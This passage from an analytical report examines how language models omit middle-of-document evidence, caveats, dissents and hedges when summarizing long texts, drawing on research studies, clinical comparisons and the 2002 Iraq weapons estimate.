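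*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarizes the usual explanation: attention gives too much weight to tokens at either end of the input, regardless of their relevance. The first few tokens, called *attention sinks*, absorb weight that isn't needed elsewhere. This explanation doesn't establish whether the bias comes from training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the U-shape exists before training and results from two ordinary parts of the model's design.

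Part of the cause is *causal masking*, which limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. Before training, the attention weights are close to equal, so in a four-token input, each token contributes about 25% to the last state after one layer. In a second layer, the last token averages four states that are already averages. The first token contributed to all four, so its share rises to ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or 52%. The fourth token contributed to only one, so its share falls to ¼ × ¼, or 6%. More layers strengthen the early tokens' advantage.

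The other part is the *residual connection*. A layer adds its result to the token's existing state instead of replacing the state, so the last token keeps some of its own content. The final column below assumes that each new state is half the old state and half the average:

| Token | One layer, attention only | Two layers, attention only | Two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
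| 1 | 25% | 52% | 26% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 39% |

The last column has a U-shape, with the most influence at the two ends and the least at the third token. This shape appears even though the model has learned nothing and the tokens have no meaning yet.

For long inputs, Chowdhury derives a formula for attention without residual connections. If *x* is a token's position as a fraction of the input and *H* is the number of layers, its influence is

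ρ(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!

With one layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere. With two layers, it gives 4.6 at a point 1% of the way through the input, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at 90%. With dozens of layers, the value halfway through is practically zero. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. They also let information skip some layers and so avoid some of the averaging, which makes the value in the middle of the input much higher in a real model than the formula alone suggests.

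Chowdhury checked the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. He measured how strongly a small change to each token would alter the final state, and the results correlated with the prediction at 0.99. The shape was the same when he removed the positional encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are and was a commonly proposed cause in earlier explanations. The trained version still had the U-shape, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence grew from about 100 to about 1,000.

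The theory proves that an untrained model of this type starts with a U-shape, given equal attention weights and some simplifications, but not that a trained model will miss a fact on page 31. Chowdhury points out that influence on the final state is not the same as accuracy, and he tests only one trained model, which is very small. Training also changes the attention weights, which is how a model learns to pick out a relevant passage wherever it appears. In Chowdhury's trained model, influence rose sharply at the boundaries between documents that he had joined without a separator.

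Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, allow for trained weights. They find that masking can amplify early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage at the end, but neither alone forces a U-shape for every set of weights. This is compatible with Chowdhury's proof for random weights, but it counts against his description of the problem as "a structural inevitability" of such models.

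Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that training helps. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, they followed Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, through further training on 200 billion tokens, three-quarters of them from long documents. They hid a sentence at different depths of an input and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model gives the correct words a lower probability. At the start, perplexity was especially high for inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens with the sentence 30 to 80% of the way through. It fell substantially as training went on.

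(C) is about 52% of the way through the specimen, inside that weak zone. (D), the dissent on page 52, is at 87%, outside it. Based on position alone, (C) would be more likely to be omitted than (D), although the dissent may be easy to drop for other reasons, such as being a footnote.

Liang and colleagues also found that the model's score on the ordinary version of this test, which records only whether it retrieves the sentence, reached 100% after 50 billion tokens of training, although perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion. A supplier's perfect score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is no more likely to omit material from the middle of the input than from the ends. The hidden sentence, about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, is also much more conspicuous than a paragraph on a quiet depot.

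### Summaries without a question

A request for a summary doesn't name the fact to look for, so the model has to decide what to include. We can't infer how well it decides from the small gaps that Li and colleagues measured. Research on summaries is older and harder to interpret.

*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut et al., 2023) extended the "lost in the middle" result to summarization. According to *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig et al., 2024), it found that models failed to use information from the middle of the documents. That finding concerns coverage, whereas Wan and colleagues studied faithfulness, asking whether a summary's statements about the middle are more often wrong.

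Errors in a summary are easy to confuse with omissions. Suppose a five-sentence summary draws each sentence correctly from a different one of five documents. A checker that compared the whole summary with one document at a time would find support for only one sentence in five and report 20% faithfulness for each document, although every sentence is accurate. Wan and colleagues avoided this by crediting each sentence to the document that supported it best. Their curves therefore show where a summary goes wrong but don't measure omissions.

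The study tested models of that period, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on news stories and scientific papers, mostly in sets of five documents or sections. On four of the six collections, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle documents than to the first or last. On a fifth, where the task was to combine conflicting news reports, the trend from first document to last was closer to a straight line. On the sixth, which had 100 documents per summary, GPT-4o and Claude did worse in the middle, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better, though its average was lower.

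Wan and colleagues then reordered the documents so that the most important ones came first, in the middle or last, which is closer to a real test of position. These are the faithfulness scores for GPT-4o:

| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
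| News (MultiNews) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Related scientific papers (MultiXScience) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| 100 documents (SummHay) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues stress that scores differed most from those for the original order, on average, when the important documents were in the middle. But that average counts improvements as well as losses. The middle was the worst position in only two of the five collections, and for the ArXiv and PubMed papers it was the best by a small margin. With 100 documents, scores were much higher when the important ones were at the end than at the beginning. The table is stronger evidence that order matters, especially for large collections, than that placing documents in the middle generally lowers scores.

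The order of a few short documents may matter very little to the summary as a whole. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias, had models including Gemma 3 and Llama 3 summarize sets of news articles with the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first. The order typically changed ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, by less than 0.02. However, leaving out one sentence about satellite images could change ROUGE-1 just as little, so such an omission may not show up in the score.

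Other work found stronger effects. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which sorting tweets by dialect could make the summaries favor whichever group came first. It also cites evidence that some models rely heavily on early content when the summary has to be very short, as a five-sentence summary of 60 pages would be. All these experiments used models from before 2026, so they may overstate the problem for a current leading model, but the small gaps in question-answering are not enough to show whether they do.

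### Coverage by tenth, and why it can mislead

*Coverage by tenth* shows which parts of a document a summary neglects. Divide the report into ten equal parts and list the important items in each. The coverage of a tenth is then

items from that tenth that the summary contains ÷ important items in that tenth

Each tenth of the specimen has six pages. The first tenth contains the key judgement (A) and the caveat about the main source (B). Passage (C) is on the first page of the sixth tenth, and (D) is in the ninth. The five-sentence summary includes only (A), so its coverage is 50% for the first tenth and zero for the sixth and ninth. The other seven tenths have no lettered passages, so they have no score. One report has far too few items to plot a curve, but an average over a few hundred reports could show a real pattern.

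Counting how many of a summary's sentences come from each tenth of the report, without a list of important items, is misleading because writers don't spread important material evenly. If the first tenth of a report held half of what mattered, a perfect summary would draw half its content from there and appear to underuse the rest. This problem is particularly likely with intelligence reports because analysts following Directive 203 put the main message up front, so a summary that uses little from the middle may have omitted nothing important.

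Sentence position predicts importance well enough to distort ordinary tests of summarizers. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an experiment in which a system that chose sentences by position alone scored 40.08 on ROUGE-1. The full system, which also used the sentences' content, scored 41.31. Nearly all of the full system's apparent skill could therefore have come from relying on where important sentences usually appear. A system that relied on position would do well on most reports but miss decisive evidence in an unusual place, such as page 31 of a long report.

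It is also unsafe to assume that the model has judged importance correctly. The same paper cites a comparison of 13 models in which their *salience*, or how much each piece of content seemed to deserve a place in the summary, correlated only weakly with people's judgements. The comparison did not control for position or length, so the true agreement on content is uncertain. Still, the weak correlation does not support the idea that whatever a model omits was unimportant.

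For (C), an agency could separate the effect of position from that of selection by moving the imagery chapter. It could put the chapter near page 10, page 31 or page 50, leave the key judgement on page 1, and ask for 100 summaries of each version. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 summaries mention the images when the chapter is in the best place and 35 when it is in the worst. The position effect is then 25 percentage points. The 40 summaries that omit the images even when the chapter is in the best place do so for some other reason, most likely because the model did not identify a quiet depot as evidence against the main judgement.

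Moving (C) to page 2 would be a poorer test. It would then be next to the key judgement, which would make the conflict obvious, and a reader might reasonably infer from its early position that the analysts thought it important. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with scientific papers, because reordering the sections broke the natural flow of the text. Testing with whole chapters reduces this problem but does not remove it.

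On present evidence, if a large recent model omitted (C), the main cause would probably be a failure to connect an uneventful observation on page 31 with a claim thirty pages earlier. The observation's position in the middle of the report would probably matter less, because such models can find a fact there when a question points to it. A small model of the kind an agency might run on a closed network could plausibly fail to find the observation or to connect it with the claim. This is an inference from question-answering results, and the proposed test on real reports could overturn it.

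### Remedies and their measured effects

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for a summary and a list of any evidence against the key judgement, with page numbers. This makes part of the job a search, and large models' search performance varies little with where the evidence appears in the input. The request also makes clear that an absence of activity could matter. None of the experiments above measured the benefit for intelligence reports, and the official would need to make the request every time, even when the summary looks fine.

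Extended reasoning is better supported. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode than without. In 38.4% of them, the ordinary mode had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had failed to pick out the most relevant document. Either fault could cause a model to overlook (C). The reasoning mode is slower and costs more, and Zhang and colleagues found that it doesn't protect against every kind of distracting text.

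Li and colleagues moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions in English. Even a short instruction to think step by step reduced the average gap between positions from 8.0 points to 3.5 across their eight models. However, GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4, so models that start with a small gap may gain nothing. Choosing among four short options is also very different from summarizing 60 pages, so the result may not carry over.

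Telling the model where to look is less reliable. When Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the documents in the middle, its summaries became more faithful to the middle document on two collections, ArXiv and the conflicting news reports. On PubMed, telling it to focus on the top documents helped faithfulness to the middle document more than telling it to focus on the middle. More elaborate methods did worse than the plain request on every collection. These included merging separate summaries, updating a running summary, and combining summaries made from every possible order of the documents. The running summaries tended to be faithful to the first or last document and less faithful to those in between. All of these scores measure faithfulness, so a method could improve coverage without raising them.

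Software can put the official's request both before and after the report. This is worth trying, especially for small models, given the recovery that Zhang and colleagues saw with a copy at the end. Repeating (C) is harder, because the software would first have to recognize that (C) matters. The analysts already know this, so they could add a sentence beside the key judgement stating that recent images show no preparations. The evidence would then no longer be only in the middle when a model read the report.

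## Caveats that the summary leaves out

If analysts move a caveat next to the key judgement, a model will almost certainly find it but may still leave it out. In the specimen, caveat (B) is already close to the key judgement, on page 4, yet the invented summary omits it and includes a sentence on the range of the missiles.

### Why caveats lose out

The caveats would have added little to the 86-word summary, even within its five-sentence limit. Changing "reports that" to "heard from a colleague that" in the third sentence would restore (B) and add three words. Adding "and one agency expects only an exercise" to the second sentence would restore most of (D), the dissent on page 52, in seven words. The limit matters mainly because it makes the model rank the report's contents, and models tend to rank caveats low.

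One reason summaries leave out caveats is that a claim makes sense without its caveat, but not the other way around. A model that picks the most important points one at a time will therefore favor claims. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, the summaries left out limits on a task far more often than the task itself, which fits this pattern.

Caveats also tend to appear in places that look unimportant. In most documents, footnotes hold secondary material and source descriptions are background. In the specimen, (D) is a footnote and (B) is part of a source description. A model trained on ordinary documents could rank both below the main text. This explanation is plausible but untested. An agency could test it by printing the same dissent as a footnote in one version of a report and as a paragraph in another.

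### Five kinds of caveat

The damage from omitting a caveat depends on what the caveat limits. Two of the examples below are in the specimen, and the other three are invented additions to it.

| Kind of caveat | Example | The reader's likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source access | (B): the officer heard of the order from a colleague | She gives his report too much weight |
| Scope | The order covers one of the state's three missile brigades | She expects a much larger move |
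| Condition | The move is likely only if talks on the border fail | She takes a conditional forecast for an unconditional one |
| Collection gap | No agency has intercepted the depot's communications since March | She takes the lack of intercepted orders as a sign that there are none |
| Dissent | (D): one agency thinks the move unlikely | She believes that the agencies agree |

Omitting a condition can greatly change a forecast. Suppose the analysts put the chance of a move at 70% if the talks fail and 5% if they succeed, and the talks have a 40% chance of failing. The overall chance of a move is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 31%. On the directive's scale 70% is "likely" and 31% is "unlikely", so a reader who sees the 70% without its condition will put the overall chance two bands too high.

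The effect of a lost dissent depends on who dissented. The midpoint of the "likely" band is 67.5%, and that of "unlikely" is 32.5%. If the official gave the dissenting agency a quarter of the weight, a weighted average would put her estimate at about 59%; if she gave it half, 50%. An agency that specializes in missile exercises would deserve more weight, so a summary that mentions "some disagreement" without naming the agency omits part of the caveat.

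Losing (B) also has a delayed effect. If a second report arrives next week from the colleague who told the officer about the order, it will look like confirmation of the first. Only a reader who knows where the officer got his information could see that both reports may have the same origin.

Scope and conditions are often in the same sentence as the claim they limit, and cutting them from that sentence is strictly a distortion rather than an omission. Since distortions are easier to detect, lost scope is also the easiest kind of missing caveat to study. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), on detecting models' errors, includes instructions for writing financial texts in which each claim applies only to a certain region, period or type of client. One such claim is that the use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in Asia-Pacific during a single quarter. A careless summarizer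 might report this as a rise everywhere.

### Lost scope in summaries of science

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest study of lost scope. It compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of 100 full medical articles.

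Two researchers coded each text as "generalized" or "restricted". A text counted as generalized if its conclusions included at least one of the following:

- a *generic*, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who had written each one, and agreement was high (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95). If the original was restricted and its summary was generalized, the model had overgeneralized.

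Peters and Chin-Yee tested all ten models on the medical abstracts, 20% of which were already generalized. The table gives the percentage of generalized summaries, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
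| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The errors mostly made conclusions broader. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed three, while LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed two. Random errors would have produced a more even split. The qualifications were in the abstracts, which are only a few hundred words long, so neither the loss of material from the middle of a long input nor a lack of space can explain much of the broadening.

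A single summary by LLaMA 3.3 left out several important details. The original abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at one of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. It also reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the doses, the period, the comparison with a placebo and the finding about body mass index.

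Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to be generalized, but this is a ratio of odds. The percentages were 89% for the summaries and 20% for the abstracts, a ratio of about four and a half. Peters and Chin-Yee also count six of the ten models as significantly worse than the originals, but one of these, ChatGPT-4.5, had a p-value of 0.047, which is above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for that analysis.

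The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarizing science, but the evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak. Its summaries generalized twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The odds that a model's summary was generalized were nearly five times those for an expert's. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the experts, with about twice their odds in one setting, and DeepSeek was furthest away, with about 29 times their odds. *Journal Watch* sets a high standard, since a university press office might exaggerate far more. The comparison suits intelligence work because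 the alternative to a machine's summary there is usually one by a trained analyst.

Across all the abstract summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. The effect differed by model. DeepSeek's rate rose by 41 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by seven. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something think of it more, but they didn't test this. Their instruction was only about adding false material and did not mention limits or conditions, so they did not measure what happens when an official asks for "every weakness in the sources and every dissent."

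Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, was a more dependable remedy. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat interfaces don't let users change this setting, but an agency running its own model could.

It is debatable how many of these changes are errors. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee take the stricter view that someone who asks only for a summary should get the original's scope, even if a broader claim would be justified. The careful reader from the first section would side with Grawitch on some cases. For example, one study found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary said that coffee "does not significantly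 increase" them. Few readers would change their minds over that difference, but the change in the dulaglutide summary would matter to a doctor deciding on a dose. The published rates include both kinds of change, so they are best read as an upper limit on omissions of scope that matter.

The newest models tested date from early 2025, and their successors may do better or worse. Nobody appears to have repeated the count on models from 2026. The closest study is a follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compared how people and models judge generics. The models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. When asked which wording was better for reporting science, ChatGPT-5 preferred generics, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. A model that prefers the broader wording will tend to use it. This suggests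 that the cause was still present in a later model, but the study did not measure how often the error occurs in that model's summaries.

The rates may not apply directly to intelligence reports, because a key judgement usually concerns one state and one event, which leaves fewer chances to turn "these patients" into "patients". But the facts supporting a judgement do have limits that a summary could drop, such as a report that applies to only one brigade or one month. Peters and Chin-Yee did not examine source descriptions or dissents.

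### Counts of omissions in medical records

Medicine has the best counts of omissions because doctors can compare a machine's note with the full record. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had models write clinical notes from consultations in 18 set-ups, and clinicians checked the notes sentence by sentence. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports hallucinations (fabricated content) at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. According to a secondhand account by Respan, a software vendor, 44% of the hallucinations were rated major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

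The hallucination and omission rates have different bases. The hallucination rate is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the much longer consultation transcripts. Comparing the rates directly makes omissions look more common but milder, and about equally dangerous overall. In absolute numbers, there were 191 hallucinations, 84 of them major, and 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major. The notes therefore had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

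More recent models show the same imbalance. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, used 256 cases of acute poisoning from a Chinese hospital. For each case, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote the record of a senior doctor's first ward round from the earlier notes on the patient. Three emergency physicians compared these with the doctors' original records without knowing who had written which. The first three rows of the table are averages per record.

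| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 5 of 256 | 8 of 256 | 2 of 256 |
| Average quality score (out of 25) | 23.30 | 24.14 | 23.86 |

The models fabricated about as often as the physicians but omitted more than twice as much. A hospital that looked only at average quality scores would have chosen DeepSeek, whose records scored higher than the physicians' but had the most omissions. Zhu and colleagues report that the models typically omitted changes in vital signs and positive findings from abdominal examinations, while the physicians typically omitted minor findings from scans.

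The harm figures are too small to support firm conclusions, and they cover every type of error, not just omissions. A ward-round record also contains a diagnosis and a plan, so writing one takes more than summarizing. Still, the study is better evidence about current systems than most, because these models were only about seven months old when it appeared in June 2026.

Smaller studies had similar but less precise results. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, raters noted more omissions of useful details, such as laboratory results and relevant history, than misreported details. They also praised the summaries for filtering out irrelevant talk. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 100 emergency visits. It found both fabrications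 and omissions, and the average error had little potential for harm.

None of these studies counted caveats separately, and some of the missing material was central. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch hospital, examined the 20 machine summaries (6.8%) that scored worst on completeness. Half lacked the course of the illness and nine lacked the management plan. A preference for main claims can't explain those omissions. The overall rates therefore mix lost caveats with lost main points, and they would not transfer directly to intelligence reports even if the texts were more alike.

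The field is also young. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review of 30 of them, only one of which had analysed the risks to patients. The hallucination rates it cites range from 1.47%, the figure from Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%.

### Specialists compared with models

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten headache specialists each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on one clinical question. A system that searched the medical literature answered the same questions using three models: a version of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions their colleagues had answered, without knowing which was which, for a total of 200 assessments.

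Each summary's completeness score started at ten and dropped by one point for each flaw, such as a missing concept, an incomplete statement or a missing key reference. The specialists' summaries averaged 8.86, Sonnet's 8.40, GPT-4o's 8.26 and Llama's 7.86. The specialists' lead over Sonnet was not statistically significant, but their leads over GPT-4o and Llama were. Even the specialists, who wrote with care and knew their readers would be critical, left things out and lost more than a point on average.

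Reviewers preferred the expert's summary in 26 of 50 comparisons and correctly identified it in 32. In written comments that help explain the preference, they valued warnings about when not to use a treatment and remarks such as that it was "too premature to draw any definitive conclusion". The scoring scheme had no category for such caveats, so a summary could have omitted one without losing a point unless a reviewer counted it as a missing concept.

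The study was small, with ten questions and summaries from early 2025. It was not quite a test of summarizing, because the specialists could draw on decades of experience while the software worked from abstracts. The software condensed each relevant abstract and then merged the results, so some of what it missed may never have reached the final step.

Other comparisons favor the models more. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports high ratings for machine summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) examines the wider belief that models have largely solved summarization, which it traces to three observations: people often prefer machine summaries to human ones, models acting as judges do too, and machine summaries contain fewer hallucinations. The paper questions how sound these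 comparisons are. Even if all three observations held, none of them measures what the summaries leave out.

Such a count needs someone who knows the source well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists recruited at a NASA research centre read a model's answers to questions about papers they had written. All ten noticed incomplete answers unprompted. In an earlier round, the system had correctly listed four ways of testing a set of microphones but left out the test conditions, such as the frequency and loudness at which engineers had measured sensitivity. The experts considered the figures misleading without those conditions. Several worried that readers who had not studied a paper closely would not know that the model had ignored a section. The model (Mixtral) was small and old, and it saw only selected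 sentences, so its error rate means little now. The worry still applies to any summary.

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose that AI tools for scientific literature should report how much they removed and how easily a reader could recover it. For the specimen, a line such as "omits one dissent (page 52)" would be enough for the official to find the right page. As with any list of caveats, though, the tool would first have to recognize that the dissent mattered.

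### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

People leave out caveats too, so it would be unfair to hold a machine to a standard that human editors don't meet. The physicians in Zhu and colleagues' study left out something relevant about twice in every three records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, the machine's summaries had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases, partly because they didn't omit important information.

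The best-documented example in intelligence also comes from human writers. On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of more than 90 pages, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Three days later the government published an unclassified white paper of about 25 pages with many of the same key judgements, and a week after that Congress authorized the use of force. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two documents in its July 2004 report. A presidential panel, usually called the WMD Commission, examined the underlying intelligence in its March 2005 report.

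The estimate itself had already left out some caveats. It said Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents. The WMD Commission found that the agencies' judgements on biological weapons relied almost entirely on one defector, codenamed Curveball, and that the estimate did not make clear to policymakers this reliance or the doubts about him. German intelligence controlled access to Curveball, and US analysts could not question him themselves. Another source who seemed to support the story was a fabricator, and his reporting went into the estimate even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002. These caveats, like (B), were about source access, and omitting them made one weak source look like several.

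Another caveat was misplaced in the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but according to the Senate committee, this view ended up in a text box about 60 pages after the passage on uranium. President Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. A White House official told reporters that July that neither the president nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate.

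The white paper lost more:

| In the classified estimate | In the public white paper | Kind of caveat lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies have little specific information on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile | Absent | Collection gap |
| The agencies lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes | Absent | Collection gap |
| The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau doubt that Iraq wants its aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges | "Some" specialists believe the tubes are probably for conventional weapons | Dissent, in part: the names are gone |
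| Air Force intelligence thinks Iraq's new drone is mainly for reconnaissance | Absent | Dissent |

The editors also cut phrases such as "we judge", which turned several assessments into statements of fact. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to a public that could not read the classified version. It pointed out that the unnamed or missing dissenters were the government's main experts, the Energy Department on centrifuges and the Air Force on drones. Readers told only that "some" specialists disagreed had no reason to give the dissent extra weight.

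Secrecy may explain some of these omissions, since a public document can't describe its sources, but admitting that information is scarce reveals very little about its source. The caveats would also have taken little space. Murray Waas reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that a one-page summary of the estimate for President Bush included the doubts about the tubes and named both departments.

Britain's public dossier of 24 September 2002 had similar faults. In July 2004 Lord Butler's official review called it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make clear enough the warnings of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's main assessments. In March 2002 the committee had described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". The dossier also repeated a report that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but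 left out that officials believed this referred to battlefield munitions, not long-range missiles. The committee's own classified assessment had left this out too, so checking the dossier against it would not have revealed the omission.

After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The Senate committee concluded that the tubes were meant for conventional rockets, as the dissenters had believed. Readers of the white paper could not have known how strong the case against the centrifuge theory was, or how little the agencies knew about the stockpile.

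It is harder to show that the missing caveats changed what happened. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, although press reports suggest that few read it in full. Restoring every caveat would not have corrected the white paper's most important error, because the estimate itself stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Work on the white paper had also begun months before the estimate, so it was not purely a summary.

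The case doesn't show how often people drop caveats, let alone how often models do. Investigators compared these documents because a war had followed and the weapons were not there, and nobody made the same comparison for the many estimates whose shorter versions did no harm. The editors were also writing for the public in the weeks before a vote on war, under pressures that don't apply to a model summarizing a report for one official. To find out whether analysts or a current model drops more caveats, an agency would have to give the same reports to both and count the caveats missing from their summaries. No agency appears to have published such a count.

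## Hedged judgements that become flat statements

A summary can also keep a claim but lose its uncertainty. Editors did this to the 2002 white paper on Iraq when they cut "we judge" from its assessments, and language models often do it when they paraphrase. *Certainty distortion* is a change in how certain a claim sounds when a model rewrites it. Deleting a hedge is a certainty distortion, while dropping a separate sentence about the analysts' confidence is an omission.

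### Rewriting the key judgement

In passage (A) of the specimen, the analysts judge with low confidence that the state is likely to move its missiles within thirty days. The table shows five ways a model might rewrite this and the probability an official would infer from each, using ODNI's likelihood scale.

| Version | Probability on the official scale | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The state is likely to move the missiles. Confidence is low. | 55–80% | Nothing (original) |
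| The state will move the missiles. | None, but it reads as 100% | Likelihood and confidence are both gone |
| The state may move the missiles. Confidence is low. | None, because "may" is not on the scale | The likelihood is now vague |
| The state is likely to move the missiles. | 55–80% | The confidence level is gone |
| It is likely, with low confidence, that the state will move the missiles. | 55–80%, but easy to misread as less | Likelihood and confidence share a sentence |
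| Analysts have low confidence that the state will move the missiles. | None, but it reads as "unlikely" | The confidence level has replaced the likelihood |

Changing "likely" to "will" omits the 20 to 45% chance that the missiles stay where they are. An official who puts air defences on alert only when the chance of a move exceeds 90% would do so after reading "will" but not "likely".

Using "may" causes the opposite error. The word fits both a 5% chance and a 90% chance, so the official has to guess the probability. If she took it to mean even odds, her estimate would be 5 to 30 percentage points too low.

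If the model drops only the confidence level, the official still sees the same probability but can't tell that the estimate is poorly supported and could change a lot with new evidence. She might plan around it as though it were well established.

Merging the two statements is risky even when nothing is missing. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, senior readers' questions showed they were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence. The last version in the table is worse, because it makes a move judged likely sound unlikely.

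When the stated confidence is high, the same substitution makes a judgement sound too certain. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses a US estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence that Iran will not" be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The sentence has no likelihood term, so "will not" implies certainty. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces ODNI's explanation that high confidence does not make a judgement a fact. Human analysts wrote the Iran sentence, but a model could easily produce one like it by merging "very unlikely" with "our confidence is high".

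Even an approved synonym can change what a reader infers. The directive treats "unlikely" and "improbable" as equivalent, both meaning 20 to 45%. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results in which the median reader put "unlikely" at 20% and "improbable" at 10%. A model that replaced "unlikely" with "improbable" in the dissent on page 52 would be following the directive, but a reader who didn't know the scale might halve her estimate. "Likely" and "probable" are safer to exchange, since the median for both was 70%.

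### Measuring a change in certainty

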